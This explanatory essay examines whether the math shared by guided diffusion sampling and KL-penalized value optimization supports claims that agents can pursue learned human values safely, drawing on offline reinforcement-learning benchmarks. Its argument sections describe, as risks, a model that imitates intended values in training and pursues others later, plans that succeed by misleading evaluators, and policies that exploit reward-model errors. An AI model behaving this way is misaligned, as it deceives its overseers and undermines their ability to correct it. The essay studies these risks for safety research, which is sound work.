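# Where the analogy between guided image sampling and optimizing values under a behavioral prior breaks down

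## The formula that guided image sampling and regularized value optimization share

A diffusion model is a machine-learning system that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Guidance steers the model during sampling so that the image matches a label, a text prompt or a numerical score. Users can make the guidance very strong and still get realistic images. The usual explanation is that the model has learned a prior, the distribution of typical images without guidance, and that guidance only reweights images that are already possible under that prior.

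An AI agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about results, can have the same two parts. Its prior is a behavioral prior, a distribution over actions or text learned from what people have done or written. The steering comes from a value model, a learned function that scores outcomes or actions as a proxy for what people want. Chatbot developers already combine the two when they train a language model to earn high ratings and penalize it for drifting from the text it originally produced. This procedure has the same mathematics as image guidance, and some writers have used the match to draw a conclusion about the safety of agents that pursue human values.

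### How a diffusion model samples

To train a diffusion model, engineers mix a random amount of noise into a real image and have a neural network predict the noise from the result. The training loss is the squared error between the predicted and true noise. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise. At each step, it estimates the noise, removes a little of it, and usually adds back a smaller amount of fresh noise. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, generally ran 250 steps per picture when they worked with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

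The predicted noise, multiplied by a negative factor that depends on the noise level, also estimates the score function ∇ log p(x), the gradient of the log probability of x. For an image, this gradient has one entry for each color channel of each pixel, and together the entries give the direction in which a small change would raise the log probability fastest. For example, for a one-dimensional bell curve centered on zero with variance one, log p(x) equals −x²/2 plus a constant, so the score is −x. It points toward the center from either side, and its magnitude grows with distance from the center.

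Sampling then takes a series of steps along the score, toward more probable images, with some randomness added so that the sampler does not get stuck at one peak. Dieleman (2022) gives this description in *Guidance* but calls it "a bit of a caricature" of current practice.

The score also does not depend on the normalizing constant, the number that makes all the probabilities sum to one and that nobody can compute for the space of all possible images. Multiplying a distribution by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, and the gradient of a constant is zero. The score of a product of two factors is therefore the sum of the gradients of their logarithms.

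### Classifier guidance

Suppose someone wants pictures of corgis from a model trained on photographs of every kind. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of images x that carry the label y:

p(x|y) = p(x) · p(y|x) / p(y)

Here p(x) is the image prior, and p(y|x) is the probability that a classifier assigns to the label "corgi" when its input is x. Take logarithms of both sides, then gradients with respect to x. The term p(y) does not contain x and drops out:

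∇ log p(x|y) = ∇ log p(x) + ∇ log p(y|x)

The diffusion model supplies the first term on the right. The second is the steering term, the change to the pixels that would most increase the classifier's confidence in the label. The sampler adds the two terms at every step. Dhariwal and Nichol trained their classifier on images with the same kind of noise as the half-finished images it has to classify during sampling.

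In practice the steering term was too weak at its natural strength, although by Bayes' rule it should need no scaling. The classifier gave the desired classes a probability of around 50% on the finished samples, but the pictures did not look like those classes. Dhariwal and Nichol therefore multiplied the steering term by a constant larger than one, which raised the classifier's probabilities to nearly 100%. Their corgi pictures were unconvincing at a scale of 1 but recognizable as corgis at a scale of 10.

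The same change shows up in their measurements on ImageNet for a model trained without labels. Precision, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones, rose from 0.56 to 0.76 when the scale increased from 1 to 10. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. Guidance improves individual images but reduces variety. Stronger guidance also doesn't always improve overall image quality, which, for a model already trained with class labels, was best by their measure at a scale of 1 and worse at 10.

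The constant is the guidance weight, w. Because w · log p(y|x) is the same as log p(y|x)^w, the strengthened score belongs to a definite distribution:

p_w(x) ∝ p(x) · p(y|x)^w

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a normalizing constant". With w = 0 the formula gives the prior, and with w = 1 it gives the answer from Bayes' rule. When w is above 1, the formula counts the classifier's evidence more than once. If two images are equally likely under the prior and the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the first is 1.8 times as likely as the second at w = 1 and about 357 times as likely at w = 10. The formula describes an idealized target that real guided samplers approximate but generally do not match.

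### Classifier-free guidance

Most image generators today steer without a separate classifier. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) raises a concern about the older method, which follows a classifier's gradient. Following that gradient is also how people build adversarial examples, inputs that fool a classifier while looking wrong or unchanged to a person. Guided images might therefore score well on classifier-based quality measures only because they fool classifiers.

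Their alternative trains one network in two modes. During training the label is present for most images and blank for the rest, with 10–20% blanks working well according to Dieleman. The same network can then estimate both the score of images with the label and the score of images in general. Rearranging Bayes' rule shows that the difference between the two scores is the steering term:

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − ∇ log p(x)

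The sampler multiplies this difference by w and adds it to the general score. The idealized target is again p(x) · p(y|x)^w, with an implicit classifier in place of a trained one. Ho and Salimans note that the match holds only for exact scores. The difference between a network's two estimates need not be the gradient of any classifier. Their w is one less than the w here because they add the weighted difference to the labelled model's score rather than to the general score.

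Dieleman attributes the improvement to a more robust gradient, because a generative model has to account for all of an image, while an ordinary classifier can take shortcuts and ignore most of it. Developers quickly took up the method. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the systems that adopted it.

### Value minus a penalty for leaving the prior

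Now let x stand for an action, a piece of text, or a trajectory, which is the full sequence of an agent's actions and the world's responses. Let p(x) be the behavioral prior and V(x) the score from the value model. An agent that simply maximized V would ignore p altogether. To keep the prior in play, designers subtract a penalty that grows as the agent's own distribution, q, moves away from p. The standard measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

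KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · log[q(x) / p(x)]

For each x, the logarithm measures how much more likely x is under the agent than under the prior, and the sum averages this over the agent's distribution. The sum is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. If the agent makes an event certain that had a 1 in 2.7 chance under the prior, the sum is one nat. If the chance was 1 in 1,000, the sum is 6.9 nats, and each further factor of ten in rarity adds 2.3. If the event had no chance under the prior, the sum is infinite, and no finite value can offset it.

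The agent's objective is expected value minus β times this divergence:

J(q) = E_q[V(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

The number β is a price: how much value the agent must gain to justify one nat of movement. Finding the best q takes only a few lines of algebra. First put both terms under one sum:

J(q) = −β · Σ q(x) · log[ q(x) / ( p(x) · exp(V(x)/β) ) ]

The expression in the inner denominator looks like a probability distribution except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution t:

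t(x) = p(x) · exp(V(x)/β) / Z

In terms of t, the objective becomes

J(q) = −β · KL(q ‖ t) + β · log Z

Z does not depend on q, so the agent can only affect the first term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best choice is q = t. The tilted distribution t is the prior reweighted by the exponential of a score. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof for whole trajectories, where the penalty applies to the total divergence, which an agent may divide unevenly among its steps.

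### The Bayesian reading

The algebra predates chatbots and was already familiar in control-as-inference, which treats choosing actions as a problem in probability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives the interpretation that matters for language models. The paper is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person will prefer, then fine-tune a language model to earn high reward, with a KL penalty for departing from the original model. The penalty worked, but few people had a clear account of why the training objective should include it.

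Korbak and colleagues treat the original language model as a prior and the reward as evidence. Suppose the reward for a text is the log probability that the text is inoffensive. Then exp(reward) is that probability, and multiplying the prior by it and renormalizing applies Bayes' rule. The result is the distribution of texts the model would produce, given that they are inoffensive, which is the tilted distribution with β = 1. Other values of β give the evidence more or less weight. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also treats the reward as specifying a log likelihood, and adds that a strong penalty corresponds to a modest update.

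On this view, fine-tuning has two parts that can fail separately. Designers first choose a target distribution, which may not capture what they want. They then need a procedure to sample from it, which may sample inaccurately. Korbak and colleagues count fine-tuning with a KL penalty as one such procedure. Generating many texts from the original model and discarding the bad ones is another.

### Matching the terms

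Setting V(x) = log p(y|x) and β = 1/w turns exp(V(x)/β) into p(y|x)^w, so the agent's tilted distribution becomes the target of image guidance. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses this substitution to treat guided sampling and value optimization as one problem. It describes the prior's factor as "naturalness" and the exponential as "high functionality". Its main application is to proteins, where the prior covers natural-looking sequences and the reward may be stability or how tightly a protein binds its target.

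| Part of the formula | Guided image sampling | Value optimization with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| What the system samples | An image | An action, a text or a trajectory |
| Prior | Image prior | Behavioral prior |
| Score | Classifier's log probability for the label | Value model's score |
| Strength of steering | Guidance weight w | 1/β |

In *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on a fixed set of recorded behavior to produce actions instead of images. They labelled each recorded action by whether it was better than average for its situation, then used classifier-free guidance to steer the model toward "better" actions. Raising the guidance weight improved performance up to a point, after which the behavior broke down. In a variant that steered toward goals and used no value model, guidance sometimes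 doubled the success rate of plain imitation.

The correspondence depends on the steering signal. In *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, Zhou and Levine (2026) study policies conditioned on the advantage A, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. Ordinary guidance toward a requested advantage y multiplies the prior by exp(−w(y − A)²/2σ²), where σ is the spread of the noise in the advantage label. This favors actions whose advantage is close to y and penalizes actions that exceed it, so the result is not the tilted distribution, prior · exp(A/β). Zhou and Levine instead steer along the difference between the conditional scores for a high and a low advantage level. The squared terms in A cancel, leaving an exponent proportional to A, and with a suitable weight the target is exactly the tilted distribution.

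### A worked example

Consider an agent with three available actions. The first is routine, and the behavioral prior gives it a probability of 0.90. The second is less common, at 0.099. The third is very rare, at 0.001. The value model scores them 0, 1 and 5. Multiplying each prior probability by exp(V/β) and dividing by the sum gives the tilted probabilities:

| Action | Prior | Value | Tilted, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.5 |
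|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.90 | 0 | about 68% | about 4% |
| Less common | 0.099 | 1 | about 20% | about 3% |
| Very rare | 0.001 | 5 | about 11% | about 93% |

At β = 1 the three products are 0.90, 0.269 and 0.148, with a sum of 1.318. The rare action is now more than a hundred times as likely as under the prior, but the routine one is still the most likely. Halving β doubles the exponent, so the rare action's multiplier rises from exp(5), about 148, to exp(10), about 22,000, which more than offsets the routine action's prior advantage of 900 to 1. The rare action overtakes the routine one when β falls below about 0.73.

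Under the prior, the expected value is about 0.10. At β = 1, the tilted distribution raises it to 0.77 and diverges from the prior by 0.49 nats, so the net objective is 0.28. Always taking the rare action would raise the expected value to 5, but the divergence would be 6.9 nats and the net objective −1.9, which is worse than leaving the prior unchanged. At β = 0.5, the penalty per nat is halved, and the tilted distribution diverges by 6.2 nats to reach an expected value of 4.7. This change in β corresponds to raising the guidance weight from 1 to 2. The calculation is the same whether the score of 5 is accurate or an error by the value model.

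### Steering without a prior

As β approaches zero, the prior stops affecting the choice among the actions it allows, and the agent takes the one that scores highest. Image researchers tried the corresponding case before diffusion models existed. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that would maximize a classifier's confidence. They found images that no person could recognize but that leading classifiers labelled with 99.99% confidence. Some looked like television static, which a classifier might label a lion.

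Two years later, *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (Nguyen, Clune and colleagues, 2016) explained such failures with the same product, p(x) · p(y|x). Its generator changed an image in small steps, with one adjustable weight on the pull toward generic images and another on the pull toward the chosen class. Earlier methods that produced fooling images in effect set the first weight to zero. With a learned prior, the generator produced many nearly photorealistic images.

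The prior need not come from a generative model, though. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) optimized images against CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a description. Adjusting the pixels directly produced the familiar noise. They then built each image as a sum of layers at resolutions from a single pixel up to 224 by 224, and optimized all the layers together, with small random shifts and added noise. This produced recognizable volcanoes and street scenes with no generative training. A classifier can therefore yield a realistic image without a generative model, but here it did so with an added constraint that favors the statistics of natural images, which Fort and Whitaker call a prior.

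Language models degrade in a similar way. Korbak and colleagues point out that without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single text with the highest reward, or on a few texts if there is a tie. Earlier experiments in translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation had shown symptoms of this collapse, with output becoming less fluent and more repetitive. It would happen even with a perfect reward model. Korbak and colleagues consider it a defect, but concede that for some tasks, such as translating a given sentence, one may want only the single best answer. They also warn of a separate problem that is closer to the fooling images. A reward model is always a proxy for what people prefer, and a language model trained against it can exploit its errors.

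### The inference in dispute

In guided image sampling, an image prior keeps a picture realistic while guidance pushes it hard toward a target. An agent that maximizes learned values minus a KL penalty has an optimum of the same mathematical form, with a behavioral prior in place of the image prior. Some writers infer that the agent could pursue learned human values hard and still be safe, because the behavioral prior would keep its conduct close to what people do.

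## The case for the analogy: a strong prior and a good judge can steer plans as they steer pictures

The comparison between learned values and learned pictures began with human faces. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists gaps in the argument that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous for humanity. One step in that argument is that human values are fragile, so an AI with almost the right values would still create a nearly worthless future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had supported this step by imagining human values with one component missing. Without boredom, for example, the preferred future might be one perfect moment repeated endlessly.

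Grace replied that leaving a component out is an odd test of fragility. A face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face either, but a network that learns from photographs doesn't leave out noses. She posted eight unselected pictures from This Person Does Not Exist, a website of computer-generated faces, almost none of which are obviously deformed. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. She thinks the fragility argument made more sense in 2009, when writing values down by hand seemed closer to the plan.

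Grace also argued that the copy need not be perfect. People differ in their values, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how a period of reflection went, so training only has to produce values within an acceptable range. It could fail to do so in two ways. Training uses a finite number of examples, so the learned values will differ somewhat from the intended ones. It might also produce a system that understands its situation and imitates the intended values until it is free to pursue others. If developers avoid the second problem, she thinks the remaining error could be very small, and more data would shrink it further.

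### The maximally face-like image

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, objected to the choice of test. He wanted to see the most face-like image possible, and he did not expect it to look human. An agent pursuing a goal looks for high-scoring outcomes, so good-looking ordinary samples are weak evidence about what it would find.

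"Maximally face-like" had two meanings. The first is the most probable face according to the generator. One commenter approximated it with StyleGAN2, which turns a list of random numbers into a face. Setting every number to zero, the center of the bell curve the numbers are drawn from, produced an ordinary human face. The second meaning is the image that a face classifier scores highest. Searches for such images had produced the fooling images of the 2010s, and both sides expected the result to be grotesque.

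Critics of the analogy said that the second meaning is the one that matters for an agent. Someone who wants an excellent essay is looking for the best essay, not the most probable one, which may be a single word repeated to the end of the page. Finding the best essay requires a judge whose scores stay accurate when a search optimizes hard for them. A face generator doesn't need such a judge, because it only has to reproduce typical faces.

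The defenders answered that the best way to get a good essay is to do neither. A guided generator samples realistic essays and makes the ones that a judge rates highly more likely. Diffusion models produce pictures in the same way, without searching for the most face-like image. The website's faces came from an older kind of system, a generative adversarial network, which trains a generator against a second network that classifies images as real or generated. If engineers froze the second network and kept training the generator against it, the generator would eventually find its defects. The defenders accepted this but saw no reason to do it. Diffusion models also avoid training one network against another, because they are trained to predict the noise that engineers added to a picture.

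More computing power does not turn a guided sampler into a maximizer either. At a fixed guidance weight, a better sampler gets closer to the tilted distribution, which still includes many lower-scoring actions. In the earlier example with three actions, a perfect sampler at β = 1 takes the very rare, highest-scoring action about 11% of the time, however long it runs, while a maximizer with the same value model takes it every time.

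### Plans in place of pictures

The defenders then applied the same method to plans instead of pictures. In their design, a diffusion model learns the distribution of trajectories, and a learned judge steers the sampling toward trajectories with high scores. The agent then carries out the resulting plan.

In a guided planner, the learned values are the steering signal, so they directly affect which plan it chooses. This addresses an objection from some critics, who thought the comparison with faces missed the point because an advanced AI would learn what people value and still might not care. Grace's second problem would remain, since a network that only imitates the intended values during training could still steer toward something else later.

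Critics objected that a model of human actions can only suggest what people would think of. Defenders replied that the planner can learn from trajectories that don't come from people. A world model, a network that predicts what follows from each action, can simulate them. Repeating this with the planner's own plans would gradually extend its range to futures that nobody has seen.

Learning the prior from simulated futures makes the planner more capable, but it loses a protection that comes from learning from human conduct, which makes inhuman conduct unlikely. The new prior makes physically impossible plans unlikely, but it may give a cruel plan and a kind one the same probability if both would work, so nearly all of the safety has to come from the judge.

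The defenders expected to have a good judge, partly because they thought plans would improve the way pictures do. In image generation, a larger generator makes pictures more realistic, a better judge makes them match the prompt more closely, and engineers can improve both together without producing grotesque faces. As a planner looks further ahead, it will propose futures unlike those in the judge's training data, and the defenders agreed that a fixed judge would then become unreliable. They proposed to keep retraining the judge alongside the planner.

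They also pointed out that networks could recognize some kinds of images better than people could, well before any network could generate realistic ones. If plans follow the same pattern, AI will become good at recognizing bad plans before it becomes good at producing dangerous ones. Developers could also test planners inside sealed simulations and spend far more time generating and judging plans than carrying them out.

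The historical pattern is real, but it is weaker evidence for plans than for pictures. Everything needed to recognize a dog is in the picture, and a person can check the answer at a glance. Judging a plan requires predicting its consequences, which may depend on events the plan does not mention. Critics added that a plan can succeed by misleading the people who evaluate it, and more labels from those people would not help then.

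The defenders conceded that a very high guidance weight could ruin the results. It produces bizarre pictures, and in a planner it produces plans with higher scores and less realism. They regarded this as a poor choice of setting, like building a good system and then deliberately damaging it. They expected designers to choose moderate weights, and an economic argument in Grace's post supports this. If hard maximization turns small errors in a goal into catastrophes, weaker versions of it should cause smaller problems for ordinary users, who would then prefer systems that stop short of it. But she notes that some of the harm would fall on other people, so the market would probably settle on more goal-directed systems than is best for society.

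### A skeleton instead of a happy child

The defenders' most useful argument was that the failure to fear is a realistic picture of something terrible, rather than a deformed face. A deformed face is an unrealistic picture, and it corresponds to an unrealistic plan, such as a robot's plan to walk through a wall, which fails when the robot tries it. The dangerous plan corresponds to a photorealistic corpse or skeleton generated in response to a request for a happy child. In that case the generator works perfectly, but the judge is too weak to tell a good result from a terrible one.

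Unrealistic plans can do harm. A surgical plan that depends on a false prediction, for example, may fail only after the first incision. But the analogy's defenders are right that a competent plan for the wrong outcome is more dangerous than a plan that cannot work.

The prior, however, gives no protection in this case. If two plans are equally likely under the prior, its contribution cancels, and their relative probability after tilting is

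t(bad) / t(good) = exp[ (V(bad) − V(good)) / β ]

Suppose the judge mistakenly scores the bad plan one point higher. At β = 1, the bad plan becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the good one, and at β = 0.5 about 7.4 times. A better generator does not change either number. In its strongest form, the analogy therefore relies on a strong prior to rule out nonsense and a good judge to rule out other bad plans.

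The argument also depends on how people build agents. One critic said that diffusion planning was far worse than tree search at finding the rare plans with very high value. Tree search, the method behind the strongest programs for games such as Go, explores possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the most promising ones. The critic added that tree search optimizes so hard that it finds errors in the world model, which is the problem that worries safety researchers. A defender replied that tree search scales poorly and that advanced agents would plan with neural networks instead. Others doubted that a pull toward typical plans could produce unusual results at all, an objection that applies even to an agent built entirely from guided samplers.

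### Exact guidance from recorded behavior

The defender who proposed planning by diffusion was unsure whether anyone had tried it. Researchers had already begun, and the analogy is now literally true in offline reinforcement learning, which trains an agent from a fixed set of recorded behavior without letting it experiment. The recordings show the actions taken in each situation and the rewards that followed. The agent should do better than the recorded behavior, but if it strays too far from it, it chooses actions whose value nobody has observed, and learned value models tend to overestimate those.

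The standard solution is the tilted distribution. Let μ(a|s) be the probability of action a in situation s according to the recordings, and let Q(s,a) be the total future reward that the value model predicts after that action, with distant rewards counting for less. The best policy under a KL penalty is

π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β)

In *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) sample from this policy with a guided diffusion model. They call the method Q-guided policy optimization (QGPO) and write the formula with the reciprocal of β.

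The difficulty is that Q scores finished actions, while a diffusion sampler needs guidance at every stage, when the action is still partly noise. A half-finished action aₜ could turn into many different finished ones. Lu and colleagues prove that the correct guidance is the gradient, with respect to aₜ, of

log E[ exp(Q(s,a)/β) | aₜ ]

The expectation runs over the finished actions that aₜ might become under the prior. Some earlier methods used the average of Q over those actions instead. Suppose one half-finished action is equally likely to end with Q/β at 0 or at 4, while another is certain to end at 2.5. The averages are 2 and 2.5, which favors the second. The exact formula gives about 3.3 and 2.5, which favors the first, because the exponential gives more weight to the possible 4.

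Other methods average the finished actions first and then score the result, which can fail in a different way. If a robot can pass a tree on the left or on the right, the average of the two actions leads into the tree. Lu and colleagues show that neither shortcut reaches the tilted distribution in general. In a two-dimensional test, their method came closer than these alternatives, especially with strong guidance.

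Their method learns the guidance by comparing actions. For each recorded situation, the behavior model proposes several actions, and the value model scores them. Each action's share is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the proposed actions. A third network, the guidance network, receives noisy versions of the same actions and learns to predict the shares. With unlimited data and network capacity, its gradient is the exact guidance. Because all the training actions come from the behavior model, the guidance network never learns from actions that the prior would not produce.

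Lu and colleagues tested QGPO on D4RL, a standard collection of simulated control tasks with recorded data. In the locomotion tasks, simple simulated bodies must run forward as fast as possible. In the harder AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot with eight motors must find its way through a maze. A score of 0 corresponds to random behavior and 100 to an expert.

| Method | Locomotion average | AntMaze average | Candidate actions per decision |
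|---|---|---|---|
| QGPO | 86.6 | 78.3 | 1 |
| Diffusion-QL | 86.3 | 25.8 | 50 |
| Diffusion-QL, single action | 75.6 | 26.5 | 1 |
| SfBC | 75.6 | 74.2 | 32 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 76.9 | 63.0 | 1 |
| Diffuser | 75.3 | not tested | 1 |

Diffusion-QL trains a diffusion policy by following the gradient of the value model, then picks among 50 candidate actions. SfBC draws 32 actions from the behavior model and chooses one with probability depending on its predicted value. Implicit Q-learning does not use a diffusion model. Diffuser (2022) is the kind of planner the analogy's defenders had in mind, one that generates whole trajectories.

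QGPO's advantage in locomotion is tiny unless Diffusion-QL is limited to a single sample. Its advantage in the mazes is much larger. QGPO scored 66.6 and 64.8 in the two largest mazes, against 59.3 and 47.5 for the best alternatives. However, SfBC beat it by 85.3 to 74.4 in one of the smaller mazes. Accurate guidance seems to matter most in difficult tasks, where the agent has to combine motor control with navigation.

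Lu and colleagues used the same training method on ImageNet pictures. They measured quality by comparing the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. At a resolution of 256 by 256 pixels, their guidance scored 4.74 and ordinary classifier guidance scored 4.59, and the pictures looked almost identical. Guidance networks trained on a color score could also shift pictures toward red, green or blue. The same procedure steered both pictures and robots, which is direct evidence that the two tasks share the same mathematics.

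### Why guidance improves a policy

QGPO needs a score that it can put into an exponential, but Frans and colleagues prove that many other scores also work. Their theorem uses the advantage A(s,a), which is how much more reward action a is expected to earn than the prior's average in situation s, assuming the prior makes all later decisions. If a function f is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises, the new policy, prior · f(A), earns at least as much expected reward as the prior.

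Within any one situation, the advantage averages zero under the prior, because it is measured relative to the prior's average. Multiplying by f moves probability from actions with a low advantage to actions with a high one, so the new average is zero or more. It is a classic result in reinforcement learning that a policy is at least as good as the prior if its average advantage is not negative across the situations it encounters. The new policy meets this condition whichever situations it encounters, because its average advantage is not negative in any of them.

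The defenders could reasonably cite this guarantee. It holds for every positive guidance weight, because raising f to a positive power keeps it nondecreasing. But it assumes that the advantages are correct and that the sampler samples exactly from its target distribution. Suppose that, in the three-action example, the value model mistakenly scores the very rare action at 5 when its true value is −50. The prior almost never takes that action, so its true expected value is about 0.05. With guidance at β = 1, the policy takes it 11% of the time, and the true expected value falls to about −5.4.

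The theorem also covers only one round of improvement. The advantages are calculated for an agent that follows the prior after the current action, so they would change once the agent followed the new policy throughout. Frans and colleagues present their method, CFGRL, as a way to turn an existing value model into a policy, not as a replacement for full reinforcement learning.

In their experiments with a value model, Frans and colleagues used the simplest possible f, which is 1 for actions at least as good as average and 0 for the rest. In the three-action example, the average value is about 0.10, so this rule removes the routine action and leaves the other two in their original proportions, 99% and 1%. Raising 1 or 0 to any positive power changes nothing, so in theory the guidance weight should have had no effect. But they found that changing it could still improve performance.

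The likely reason is the problem Lu and colleagues identified. A half-finished action has only some probability of ending up above average. Suppose this probability is 0.9 for one half-finished action and 0.5 for another. The exact guidance for a yes-or-no rule favors the first by a factor of 1.8 at every weight. A sampler with a weight of 3 cubes that factor to about 5.8, so it moves further away from actions that might turn out badly. The resulting distribution differs from the one in the formula and is apparently more useful. Zhou and Levine's 2026 method makes the weight matter in theory as well.

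In image guidance, the corgi pictures also needed a much higher weight than Bayes' rule gives. In both fields, the formula led researchers to a good method, but they had to find the best weight by trial and error.

### Guided policies for simulated robots

Diffusion models and their close relatives are already among the strongest methods for teaching robots by imitation. Frans and colleagues report that most of these systems do not use guidance. To find out what guidance adds, they gave several methods the same value model and compared the policies each one extracted from it. They used nine tasks from OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation problems, and eight from Robomimic, whose data come from people operating simulated robot arms.

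CFGRL had the highest average success rate, or tied for it, on 13 of the 17 tasks. The main alternatives were advantage-weighted regression, which imitates the recordings but gives better actions more weight, and flow Q-learning, which trains a generative policy to score well while staying close to the recordings. The table shows some of CFGRL's clearest wins and all of its larger losses.

| Task | CFGRL | Best alternative |
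|---|---|---|
| Fitting a square nut, skilled operators | 50.0% | 15.6% |
| Fitting a square nut, mixed operators | 16.7% | 3.3% |
| Moving a can, mixed operators | 77.8% | 64.4% |
| Ant robot moving a ball | 41.7% | 31.7% |
| Moving one cube | 45.8% | 56.7% |
| Ant maze with teleporters | 19.2% | 37.5% |
| Large point maze | 75.0% | 98.3% |

Many of the averages are uncertain because each comes from only four training runs. The standard deviation for the large point maze, for instance, is 43 percentage points. The Robomimic results are more consistent, and CFGRL came first or tied for first on all eight. A method that trained a simpler policy along the value model's gradient, with a penalty for departing from the recorded behavior, succeeded at most 8.3% of the time on the OGBench tasks. That fits the defenders' view that a judge works better when it steers a good generative model, although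 the methods also differ in other ways.

For the variant without a value model, Frans and colleagues trained a policy to imitate recorded behavior, given the goal that the recording later reached. Plain imitation corresponds to a guidance weight of 1, and CFGRL raised the weight to 3. The success rate rose from 4% to 30% in a giant point maze and from 13% to 37% in a task where the robot had to move a cube using only camera images. In a two-level version, where one policy chose intermediate goals and another pursued them, success in a maze with a simulated humanoid rose from 23% to 64%. Every method stayed near zero on the hardest puzzles, where guidance could not supply skills missing from the recordings.

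More guidance improved performance only up to what Frans and colleagues call a "divergence point". In the tests with a value model, they tried five weights between 1 and 3. An operator can change the weight after training, while most competing methods need a new training run for each penalty strength. This supports the defenders' view that the weight is an ordinary setting designers can correct. But to find the right setting, someone has to know when performance starts to fall. That is easy in these benchmarks, because the designers wrote the reward and a simulator can check whether the robot reached the goal. There is no such check for a value model that stands in for human values, and its scores may keep rising after the results get worse.

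The tasks are also short. The robot makes one attempt and then the simulator resets, so the result has no lasting consequences. Frans and colleagues did not test CFGRL on physical robots. The Robomimic policies come closest to the agent in the original argument because their prior comes from human behavior, but that behavior consists of brief arm movements by people who were all trying to complete the task.

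## The case against: image guidance succeeds by asking for typical things

Critics of the analogy accept that a prior keeps guided pictures realistic. They object that a KL penalty makes an agent give up value whenever the best action is rare under the prior. Almost nothing is lost with faces, because the user wants an ordinary face and the training photographs are full of them. But people would want an advanced agent largely for results that nobody has achieved, and those are rare under any prior based on past behavior.

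Suppose that one image in a hundred under the prior shows a good face. Producing a good face every time then incurs a KL penalty of log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If a valuable new kind of plan has a one-in-a-billion chance under a behavioral prior, choosing it every time incurs a penalty of 20.7 nats. At β = 1, this is worthwhile only if the plan's value exceeds that of ordinary plans by more than 20.7 points. The designer can lower β, but this also amplifies every error in the value model.

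One critic turned the objection into a prediction. Train a diffusion model on every kind of image except those containing faces, then use a classifier to guide it toward faces. The critic expected good faces to be very hard or impossible to get, and most results to look weird and nightmarish. The tilted distribution shows why this might happen. For a good face and a deformed one,

t(good) / t(deformed) = [p(good) / p(deformed)] · exp[ (V(good) − V(deformed)) / β ]

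Suppose the classifier scores good and deformed faces equally, so that the exponential is 1. Guidance at any weight then keeps the prior's ratio between them. An ordinary image prior might make good faces 10,000 times as likely as deformed ones, while a model trained without faces might make deformed faces 1,000 times as likely as good ones. To reverse the latter ratio, the classifier would have to score good faces higher by at least 6.9β. The critic did not report an experiment, and a real network might do better by combining what it learned from other images.

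The same objection applied to actions is that a model of human actions can only suggest what people would think of. Such a model might work faster and more cheaply than a person, but it would repeat people's mistakes. The critic who made the prediction about faces added that an agent cannot predict outcomes perfectly, so in practice the penalty applies to unusual plans, including those with good results. Most good futures may also look strange to people today.

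The same limit is an argument for the safety of imitation. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so an accurate imitator of people would be very unlikely to do so. A prior that confines an agent more closely to human conduct strengthens this protection but leaves the agent less able to do anything new.

Defenders of the analogy replied that regularization, the general name for penalties of this kind, often improves machine-learning systems, so it would be extraordinary if every increase in the penalty made performance worse. They also pointed to their proposal to retrain a planner on its own simulated plans, and noted that people have little difficulty planning for strange futures.

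### What retraining adds

*Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compares guidance with retraining in a simplified setting. The data have many dimensions but vary only within a subspace with far fewer, just as photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. A sampler that simply follows the gradient of an objective can leave the subspace and lose the structure of the data. The paper's alternative predicts the finished sample from the half-finished one, compares its expected score with a target, and follows the gradient that reduces the difference.

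They prove that this guidance always points along the subspace. That protects realism, but it also means stronger guidance cannot produce anything outside the subspace.

Even inside the subspace, guidance has a limit. For a simple linear model and an objective without separate peaks, repeated guidance moves the average sample toward the maximum of

f(x) − (λ/2) · Σ (xᵢ − mᵢ)² / sᵢ²

Here f is the objective, and mᵢ and sᵢ² are the average and variance of the training data in direction i. Half of the sum is the KL divergence between two bell curves of the same shape, one centered on the data's average and one on x, so λ has the same role as β. The penalty for moving one unit from the average is 0.5λ in a direction where the data have a variance of 1, and 50λ where the variance is 0.01. The theorem requires λ to exceed a threshold that depends on how sharply the objective curves. Guo and colleagues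 conclude that guidance alone cannot reach the global maximum.

Retraining removes this limit. In each round, the system generates guided samples, mixes them with the original data, and trains on the mixture. Under similar assumptions, the gap between the average sample and the best point in the subspace then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of rounds. In a simulation with 64-dimensional data on a 16-dimensional subspace, samples from guidance alone stalled below the maximum and stayed mostly near the original data. With retraining, the samples reached the maximum and moved outside the original distribution, but they also drifted further off the subspace.

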